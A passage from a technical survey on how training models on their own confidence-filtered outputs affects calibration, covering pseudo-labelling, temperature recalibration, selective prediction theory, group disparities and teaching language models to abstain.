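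| Most confident half of the answers* | 0.830 | +0.046 | 0.725 |

*One random seed only.

Training on each answer twice caused most of the loss of entropy, and top-p sampling caused the rest. With one pass and exact sampling, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, but the model became underconfident on the multiple-choice test. Stable entropy on a model's own answers therefore doesn't guarantee stable calibration on other questions.

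### The effect of the confidence filter

The last two rows of the table show the most direct test of self-filtering. One model trained only on the more confident half of its answers in each round. The control trained on a random half for the same number of steps.

The filtered model ended with a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for the control, and lost entropy faster. The theory predicts changes in this direction because the filter selects the answers with the lowest entropy. But the filtered model was run with only one seed, and the control's drift varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.021. Sumit and colleagues describe the result as a warning.

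The filter doesn't seem to have damaged the ranking. The final AUROC was 0.725 with the filter and 0.721 with the random half, and accuracy was 56.2% and 56.4%, respectively. In this experiment, the filter mainly changed how confident the model was overall.

The unfiltered standard version drifted almost as much as the filtered one, but it trained on twice as many answers. Training on a random half of the answers removed the drift, while training on a half selected by confidence did not. A fair test of a filter therefore needs a control trained on the same number of answers.

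### Overconfidence in image classifiers

Image classifiers also become overconfident when they train on pseudo-labels, even if they train on true labels too. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) compared FixMatch and two newer methods, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, with a model trained only on the labelled images. On CIFAR-100, all three methods were more accurate than this baseline but less well calibrated.

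With 200 labelled images, FixMatch had an error rate of 31.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.278. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%, compared with an accuracy of 69%. FreeMatch did better, with an error rate of 23.9% and an ECE of 0.183.

Mishra and colleagues give an explanation similar to the hard-label argument. When the model predicts the same class for FixMatch's slightly altered and heavily distorted copies of an image, the loss is −log of the model's highest class probability on the distorted copy. This loss, called min-entropy, falls only if the model becomes more confident in the class it already predicts. After the early part of training, the two predictions matched for more than 80% of the unlabelled images that passed the threshold.

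Minimizing min-entropy pushes the model strongly toward its top prediction even when it is unsure. With two classes at 55% and 45%, the slope of min-entropy is about nine times as steep as that of ordinary entropy, so training can quickly reinforce an early mistake. The confidence threshold gives some protection, but it applies only to the slightly altered version of each example, and the model may still be unsure about the distorted copy.

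Mishra and colleagues added a penalty on large gaps between the top logit and the others. This reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) in all 18 combinations of method and dataset setting, and the error rate in 16. For FixMatch with 200 labels, the ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.216. The selection rule stayed the same, so at least part of the miscalibration came from the loss rather than the threshold.

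Sources disagree on whether a high threshold helps or harms calibration. Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning*, treat a high threshold as protection against confirmation bias. When they varied FixMatch's threshold on CIFAR-100, lower ECE tended to go with higher accuracy, although the trend was noisy. *CalibrateMix* (2025) attributes worse calibration to FixMatch's high threshold.

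Both views may be right, because they involve different comparisons. A strict threshold lets in fewer wrong pseudo-labels than a loose one. But with either threshold, training on hard pseudo-labels can make the model more confident than training on the labelled images alone.

Some methods try to improve the confidence scores before using them for selection. *CaliMatch* (2025) calibrates the network before applying the threshold. Loh and colleagues sample several versions of the network's final layer and average their predictions. They accept a pseudo-label only if the predictions vary little, and report accuracy gains of up to 15.9%.

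### Filters that check correctness

A correctness filter removes known errors, so hard labels can't hide them in the same way. But the model then never trains on examples of its own failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident.

The EPICAR paper tests its method on MATH problems with six models. The baseline, STaR, trains for three rounds on solutions filtered for correctness. EPICAR also trains on correct solutions but adds a second task, in which the model sees one of its solutions and is trained to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The training label is "yes" for right answers and "no" for wrong ones. In all versions, the confidence score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

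| Model | ECE: original | ECE: STaR | ECE: EPICAR | AUROC: original | AUROC: STaR | AUROC: EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
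| Qwen3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

The evidence that STaR harms calibration is weaker than Yeom and colleagues suggest. ECE rose in three of the six models, with a large increase only in Qwen3-4B, and fell in the other three. AUROC improved in four of the six.

The benefit of training on failures is clearer. EPICAR had a higher AUROC than STaR in every model, although its ECE was worse in two of them. On GSM8K problems, which the models hadn't trained on, Qwen3-8B was better at telling right answers from wrong ones with EPICAR than with STaR (AUROC of 0.722 compared with 0.678), but its stated probabilities were less accurate (ECE of 0.364 compared with 0.215).

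Another experiment shows that training partly on a model's own answers can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. For mathematics and trivia, the training set contained the model's own correct solutions. It also included examples in which the model judged its own answers. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

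Two other training methods didn't match this result on the same data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, had an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.809. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, had an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.785. Xie and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, while the other two methods keep increasing the probability of answers with even a slight advantage.

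That explanation also shows why the result doesn't extend to a confidence filter. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data will be well calibrated only if the data show how often it is wrong. Here the labels supplied that information, and the test used the same seven tasks as the training. A confidence filter with hard labels instead treats every kept answer as correct.

A model's unchecked ratings of its own answers are a poor substitute for such labels. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, are much worse calibrated than their base versions. It also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own instead of the user's.

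### Overconfidence from extra information

Confidence can also rise without a threshold when the training targets come from a model that had more information. This happens in on-policy distillation, where the same model often serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra material such as a worked solution, while the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

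Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show why this can distort confidence. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and let μ_T(x, z) be the chance with extra material z. If the material helps on average, then

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

A student that copies the teacher's confidence will therefore be overconfident. The student can't correct for this by calculating μ_T, because μ_T depends on material the student doesn't have. The best estimate it can make from the question alone is its own success rate, μ(x).

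Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*). It scored 30% without help and 98% when the prompt contained a full solution. Confidence of 98% would be well calibrated only when the prompt contained the solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested two distillation methods on two models and two kinds of task, answering science questions and using software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight combinations. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 89.7% to 97.2%.

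The paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but its figures show the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowing in all eight cases, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. In the science example, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, and the gap shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. The models were still very overconfident after distillation.

Extra information can also change how a model reasons. Kim and colleagues counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used them 182.5 times per response without help and 8.8 times when given a full solution. The responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

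In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 800 correct unaided responses and, separately, on 800 correct solution-guided ones. A correctness filter would have accepted both sets. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones.

The guided responses were much shorter as well as more certain, so missing steps may explain part of the loss. To isolate the effect of doubt, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during reinforcement learning. Performance fell again, though by less than under distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for two models trained on 800 of their own correct solutions without expressions of doubt. On an AIME test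 of only 30 problems, one model went from solving four (13.3%) to two (6.7%), and the other from five (16.7%) to one (3.3%).

Removing expressions of doubt doesn't always reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues point to earlier results in which self-distillation improved scores on chemistry questions while shortening the responses. That dataset had only six main types of problem, and the test questions covered the same types. Expressions of doubt seem to matter more when problems are unfamiliar.

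A confidence filter that favors predictable wording could also remove hesitant solutions, but these experiments don't test that because they don't use one.

### What one temperature can repair

If training changes only a model's overall confidence, a single new temperature should correct it. Sumit and colleagues tested entropy matching, which sets this temperature using unlabelled questions instead of labelled examples. After each round, it chooses the temperature that gives the new model the same average entropy as the calibrated original.

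The table shows the ECE after five rounds with three ways of setting the temperature. It covers the standard loop, a version with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, and versions that use reference answers.

| Version | Original temperature | Entropy matching | New temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
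| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching worked almost as well as setting the temperature from labels. It helped most where the model had become underconfident, as it had with focal loss and reference answers. In the standard loop, changing the temperature made little difference because the drift was small. Entropy matching did less well after label smoothing, which trains a model on slightly softened targets. Its ECE there was 0.102, compared with 0.081 for a temperature set from labels.

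Combining focal loss with entropy matching improved both the calibration and the discrimination of confidence scores. Focal loss raised the AUROC to 0.742, compared with 0.704 in the standard loop. The temperature set by entropy matching removed most of the underconfidence that focal loss caused. After recalibration, the AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop.

Entropy matching still needs labels to calibrate the original model, and it assumes that the model's average certainty should stay the same. That assumption was reasonable in this experiment, where accuracy hardly changed. In the PaLM experiment, however, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 17 percentage points. If entropy matching had held average confidence near the old accuracy, the model would have been underconfident by about that much.

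*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. It trains a model's confidence to match P(True), a self-rating that is usually better calibrated than stated confidence, and updates the model when the type of question changes. The method reduced ECE by 56% to 78% across four small models. These models improved by learning from their own output, but the target was a probability rather than a hard label.

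The timing of recalibration also matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models answer multiple-choice questions, criticize their answers and revise them over several rounds. They report that overconfidence grew with each round. In most versions, the models received new prompts without any change to their parameters, so the results concern repeated revision and not training.

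Only the "tuned" versions involved training, on an existing dataset of self-corrections rather than answers selected by confidence. Fine-tuning improved the calibration of Llama-2-7B but worsened that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about self-filtering.

Huang, Li and colleagues also compared recalibrating before the revisions, after each one, and once at the end. In their abstract they recommend recalibrating after each revision, but in their results section and conclusion they favor doing it once at the end. Recalibrating before the revisions worked poorly, probably because the revisions changed the models' confidence again.

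A single temperature can't correct changes that differ between topics. Suppose a model is right on 90% of arithmetic questions and 90% of history questions, with two possible answers to each, and gives every answer 90% confidence. Filtered training then raises its confidence in arithmetic to 99%, because most of those answers pass the filter, and leaves its confidence in history at 90%. A temperature of about 1.36 brings average confidence back to 90%, but confidence is now 97% in arithmetic and 83% in history, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.045 to about 0.07.

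Temperature scaling is also limited when the score comes from a choice between "yes" and "no", because raising the temperature moves a high score towards 50% but never below it. If a model outputs "yes" for all its answers and only 13% are right, it will remain overconfident by at least 37 percentage points. This probably explains why temperature scaling left Llama-3-8B with an ECE of 0.381 after STaR training in Yeom and colleagues' experiment.

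Calibration damage is hardest to repair when confidence no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on the tool tasks, one distillation method reduced this rate from 39.6% to 8.5%, while ECE barely moved, from 0.324 to 0.321. Average confidence was 99.6%, so most of the comparisons were probably ties. With the same method, the rate rose in two of the four combinations of model and task.

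Any formula that converts one score into another gives tied answers the same new score, so recalibration can't separate them. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the training target. They had the model attempt each question several times and trained its stated confidence to match the share of answers that were right. On the tool tasks, this raised the ranking rate to 55.5% and accuracy from 67.6% to 70.6%. Average confidence came within a percentage point of accuracy, but the ECE was still 0.228 because confidence remained too high for some answers and too low for others.

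## Confidence thresholds in selective prediction and in training

Many deployed systems use selective prediction, which means they give users an answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. The theory of selective prediction dates from the 1950s. Some of it carries over to self-filtering pipelines, which apply the same kind of threshold to training data. But the theory assumes that the system can leave cases below the threshold unanswered, and a model trained on filtered data usually has to answer them.

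### An answerer and a gate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective predictor as a pair (f, g). The answerer f produces an answer to every question x. The gate g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it says "don't know". Two numbers describe the performance of the pair:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[g(x) × ℓ(x)] / E[g(x)]

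Here ℓ(x) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. For the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the curve has three points:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
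| 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 145 | 80% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 325 | 100% | 32.5% |

Measuring a model's accuracy at only one level of coverage, the share of questions it answers, can mislead. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives a wrong answer to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed.

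A stricter confidence threshold lowers the error rate only if the score tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.398, so right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.738. With whole-answer probability as the score, a stricter threshold would tend to increase the error rate, and a training filter would favor the misconceptions.

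### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and no answer earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0 when p > λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm.

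The rule requires the true probability of being right, so a miscalibrated score can lead to the wrong decision. With λ = 2, the threshold is 0.67. The middling group in the example has a confidence of 0.75, so the gate lets its answers through, but only 60% of them are right. The right answers earn 180 points and the wrong ones lose 240, so the system would score 365 points by answering both groups, compared with 425 by answering only the easy questions.

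Some developers can't assign a numerical penalty to errors, so they set a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these goals lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, withholds it if that loss is above a cutoff, and chooses at random whether to give it if the loss equals the cutoff. With a maximum risk of 10%, for example, the best gate for the 1,000 questions would admit all the easy questions and about 83 of the 300 middling ones, chosen at random.

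For any fixed predictor, the best rule for abstaining is a threshold on the true expected loss for each input, which a confidence score only approximates. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the predictor is already the best possible one. They instead train the predictor together with a separate function that decides when to abstain.

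### What the risk guarantees cover

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked whether a selective predictor could avoid errors altogether. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that one rule in a known set of candidates is exactly right. Their method finds every candidate that fits the labelled examples and answers only where all these candidates agree.

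Suppose the true rule labels a number "high" if it is above some whole-number cutoff between 0 and 100. The examples show that 30 is not high and 40 is. The cutoff could be anything from 30 to 39, so the predictor declines to label the numbers from 31 to 39 and labels the rest. It can't make a mistake, because the true cutoff is among the candidates. Checking whether a language model's attempts agree is a similar method, but it lacks this guarantee because all of the attempts could be wrong.

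The zero error rate holds for any question, but the guarantee on coverage requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. With a finite set of candidates, the share of questions that the predictor declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, coverage has no general guarantee, and for some distributions a linear classifier that must never err has to decline every question. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that their optimal gate is not a threshold on confidence.

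*Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), by the same two researchers, drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists. Under certain conditions, a predictor that may abstain on a shrinking share of cases can match the best available rule on the rest. Finding this predictor exactly takes too much computing, so the researchers approximate it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's later method works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. It needs a labelled sample drawn independently from the distribution that the system will face. The method sorts the sample by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the n examples above it and the k errors among them. It then solves for b in

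Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where j runs from 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n examples. If the true error rate were b, there would be only a probability δ of seeing k errors or fewer, so b is an upper limit on the risk. A binary search finds a threshold with a limit close to the target, and the method divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

Setting a strict limit on the error rate requires many labeled examples. Even if 500 accepted answers were all correct, the limit for a single threshold with δ = 0.001 would be 1.4%.

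Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 labelled images and a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. For a maximum risk of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of them wrong. For a maximum of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the confidence score, though a poor score may leave the limit far above the target. It covers only the average error rate on accepted cases.

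### Withholding an answer and deleting a case

When a deployed model withholds an answer because its confidence is below a threshold, the user sees "don't know" and can ask someone else, and the developers can count these cases or lower the threshold. When the same threshold filters training data, these cases are dropped from the training set. Unless the next model also has a threshold for withholding answers, it has to answer questions of a kind it never trained on.

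This changes the meaning of selective risk. The overall error rate is

risk = coverage × (risk on kept cases) + (1 − coverage) × (risk on discarded cases)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%. Franc and colleagues point out that answers in the rejected region don't count towards selective risk, so even an optimal predictor's answers there can be arbitrary. This is harmless if nobody sees those answers, but if a new model keeps the 5% error rate on easy questions and has no gate, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

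The guarantee for accepted answers also applies to the labels in the training set if developers check a random sample of the unfiltered pool and use it to choose the threshold. The limit on selective risk is then also a limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem for automatic labelling in this way.

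In *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove a similar limit for a multi-round procedure modelled on commercial labelling services. Each round trains a model on human labels and uses a random human-labelled validation sample to set a confidence threshold. The model labels the cases above the threshold, and people label some of the rest. The procedure then removes the machine-labelled region from both the pool and the validation sample, so the two still match in the next round.

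In one test, the points formed two circles, one inside the other, and the model could only draw straight lines. No line gets more than half of the points right. A threshold on a single trained model labelled about 25% of the points, while the repeated procedure labelled almost all of them with less than 1% error.

Unlike in self-filtering, the model never trains on its own labels, and low-confidence cases stay in the pool until a later model or a person labels them. The final dataset therefore covers the whole pool. The number of validation labels sufficient for the proof grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving that error takes about four times as many labels. The proof limits the errors in the dataset, but not the errors of a model that someone later trains on it.

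Chow's rule doesn't carry over to choosing training data, because discarding an example doesn't have a fixed value of 0 points. The value depends on what else is in the training set and on which questions the next model will get. A larger set with some errors can be better than a smaller, correct one, as with Lin and colleagues' image judge. The threshold that gives users the best answers may therefore be a poor one for filtering training data.

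### Validation data from the same filter

If developers filter a dataset before splitting it into training and validation sets, the validation set contains only cases that passed the threshold. In the example, checking that set against correct answers would show a 5% error rate, although the model is wrong on 32.5% of the pool.

The 5% figure is correct for a system that withholds every answer below 0.9 confidence, but wrong for one that answers everything. Neither more filtered data nor weighting can correct this error, because the filter breaks the positivity condition.

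Filtered validation can also select the wrong model. Suppose developers choose between two new models with these accuracies:

| Model | Easy | Middling | Hard | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 50% | 5% | 64% |
| B | 94% | 70% | 20% | 72% |

The filtered data contain only easy questions, so model A appears 2 points better, although it is 8 points worse on the whole pool.

Adding a gate to the new model helps only if the developers choose its threshold again. Suppose training leaves the model's answers unchanged but raises its confidence on the middling group from 0.75 to 0.92. The old threshold of 0.9 would then admit that group, and the selective risk would rise from 5% to 18.1%. This rise in confidence is invented, but the experiments on hard labels suggest that training is likely to raise confidence.

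### Confidence estimators with too narrow a range

A gate can use a separate model, often called a calibrator, that estimates whether an answer is right. If developers fit the calibrator only on kept cases, it has few or no examples of low-confidence answers, which statisticians call range restriction.

The confidence score has an AUROC of 0.88 on the full pool of 1,000 answers and 0.78 on the 800 with scores of at least 0.7. On the 500 with scores of at least 0.9, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same score. Fitting a calibrator on those 500 would therefore reveal no relationship between confidence and accuracy.

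Real scores vary above the threshold, so the loss is usually less complete. In the earlier normal model, where half the variance of the score is noise, the correlation between the score and the true log-odds is 0.71 in the whole pool. It falls to 0.52 in the top half and 0.38 in the top tenth. Selecting on the score doesn't change the average true log-odds at each score, so a calibrator with the right functional form could still recover the relationship. But it has less variation to learn from and must extrapolate to every score below the threshold.

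In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how much unfamiliar examples help a calibrator. Their answerer trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from another dataset that neither the answerer nor the calibrator had trained on. The answerer correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions but only 18% to 48% of questions from the study's five other datasets.

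The model's confidence didn't fall far enough on the unfamiliar questions to match its lower accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold admitted too many of the unfamiliar ones.

The calibrator used the lengths of the passage and the answer, along with the model's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues fitted one version on SQuAD alone and another on an equal mix of SQuAD and a third dataset. Both versions used the same total number of examples. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while meeting a required accuracy.

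| Score used by the gate | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, familiar data only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, familiar and unfamiliar data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Unfamiliar examples helped even though they came from a different dataset than the unfamiliar test questions, and they helped most when the two datasets were alike. When all the test questions came from the same source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the model's own confidence.

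This is only indirect evidence about self-filtering. The SQuAD examples were familiar, but nobody had removed the low-confidence ones, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving out some kinds of question, not a range of confidence scores. A confidence filter that discards most questions of an unfamiliar kind leaves out both, so the loss could be larger.

A more recent test shows that a better ranking isn't always enough. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scorer on 2,000 TriviaQA questions to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. They used a rescaled version of Chow's scoring, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Compared with the model's calibrated self-rating, the scorer raised average coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

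The scorer's ranking carried over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, better than its calibration did. The scorer also improved the AUROC there, from 0.648 to 0.787, but its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than the 0 for never answering. At the threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of the answers should have been wrong, but the grading program marked 33.8% as wrong. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the program had rejected. Correcting those labels raised the average score to −0.004, too close to 0 to show whether answering was worthwhile.

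Retraining the model that answers can also make an existing gate less reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise three models' accuracy on factual questions by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but the models' own confidence signals often became worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, largely kept its ranking ability when they refitted it on the new model. Refitting requires answers known to be correct or incorrect, and in a self-filtering pipeline these would have to include some that the filter discarded.

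### Gaps between groups

A confidence threshold that lowers the average error rate can still make some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets where a misleading clue often goes with the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube. A model that looks for the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

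As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on every dataset, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less or got worse. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell, and the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

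Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of a right answer or minus the confidence of a wrong one. The gate withholds answers with margins between −τ and τ. If F(τ) is the share of margins below τ, accuracy among the answers it gives is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

For normal and many other symmetric margin distributions, raising the threshold provably improves accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%. The table shows three groups whose margins have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

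| Average margin | Accuracy without a gate | Coverage at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 24 points to 27, and the third group ends up with mostly wrong answers.

If the same model and threshold selected training data, a group's coverage would be the share of its questions that remained, and its selective accuracy would be the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. In the third group, 82% of those labels would be wrong. A model trained on them might then perform worse on the group, but this is an inference, because Jones and colleagues only withheld low-confidence answers and didn't train on the rest. FixMatch's bias towards classes with many labels is consistent with that inference.

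Jones and colleagues reduced the accuracy gaps between groups with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The confidence threshold then improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training and computes its losses from the correct answers. With pseudo-labels, a group on which the model was confidently wrong would have a low loss, so the method would give that group little weight.

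## What a model learns to do when it does not know

When a model has low confidence on a question, developers can delete the question, train the model on its best guess, or keep the question and change the answer to "I'm not sure". Only the last option adds examples of abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

### Delete, guess or relabel

Under Chow's scoring with λ = 1, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. In the pool of 1,000 questions, the model should therefore answer the middling group, where it is right 60% of the time, and abstain on the hard group, where it is right 10% of the time.

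If the model answers everything, it gets 675 questions right and 325 wrong, and scores 350 points. If it abstains on the 200 hard questions, it gets 655 right and 145 wrong, and scores 510. The table shows what the new model would learn from each treatment, assuming it copies the behavior in its training data and is right as often as the old one.

| Treatment | Training examples | Behavior shown on hard questions | Score |
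|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything below 0.9 | 500 answers | None | Not determined |
| Train on the guesses | 1,000 answers | Answer | 350 |
| Relabel everything below 0.9 | 500 answers, 500 abstentions | Abstain | 450 |
| Relabel everything below 0.7 | 800 answers, 200 abstentions | Abstain | 510 |

The 500 cases left after deletion all contain an answer, so none of them shows the abstaining that would earn the extra 160 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would keep 800 cases, but still no abstentions. A model that always answers fits this training set perfectly. The new model might still abstain sometimes if it did so before training, but training on the kept data wouldn't encourage it to.

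Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument in *R-Tuning* about ordinary fine-tuning, where people supply the answers. They argued that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess because it is never trained to admit ignorance. Their method first has the model answer every training question. Each training example then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

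### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how such labels work. If a training question is beyond a model's knowledge, the model struggles to learn how to find the answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best guess of this kind ignores the question:

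P* = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the loss. With the usual training loss, the probability of each target under P* equals its frequency among these examples. If every unfamiliar example has the target "I don't know", P* gives that response a probability of 1.

Kang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B to answer multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four options, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

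One experiment compared three models trained on trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. The control model had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions did not depend on familiarity. To teach a model to abstain when it does not know, the "I don't know" labels therefore have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to it.

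Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when abstaining scored 0.

Under this account, a model trained on guesses learns to guess by default when it does not know. If filtering deletes the unfamiliar examples, the account makes no prediction about the default, because it derives the default from a sum over those examples.

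### Relabelling without correct answers

R-Tuning's main version needs the correct answers to decide which questions to mark as unsure. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether a confidence score could replace the correct answers. Their score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer, measured once before training. The training target was "I'm not sure" for the lowest-scoring questions and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest.

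The experiment covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The 700 test questions came from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and shared no people, places or other subjects with the training questions. A separate model judged the answers. The table shows the share of answered questions that each model got wrong, and the last column shows how many questions the model with confidence-based relabelling answered.

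| Model | Original | Trained on all its own answers | Relabelled using correct answers | Relabelled by confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.19 |
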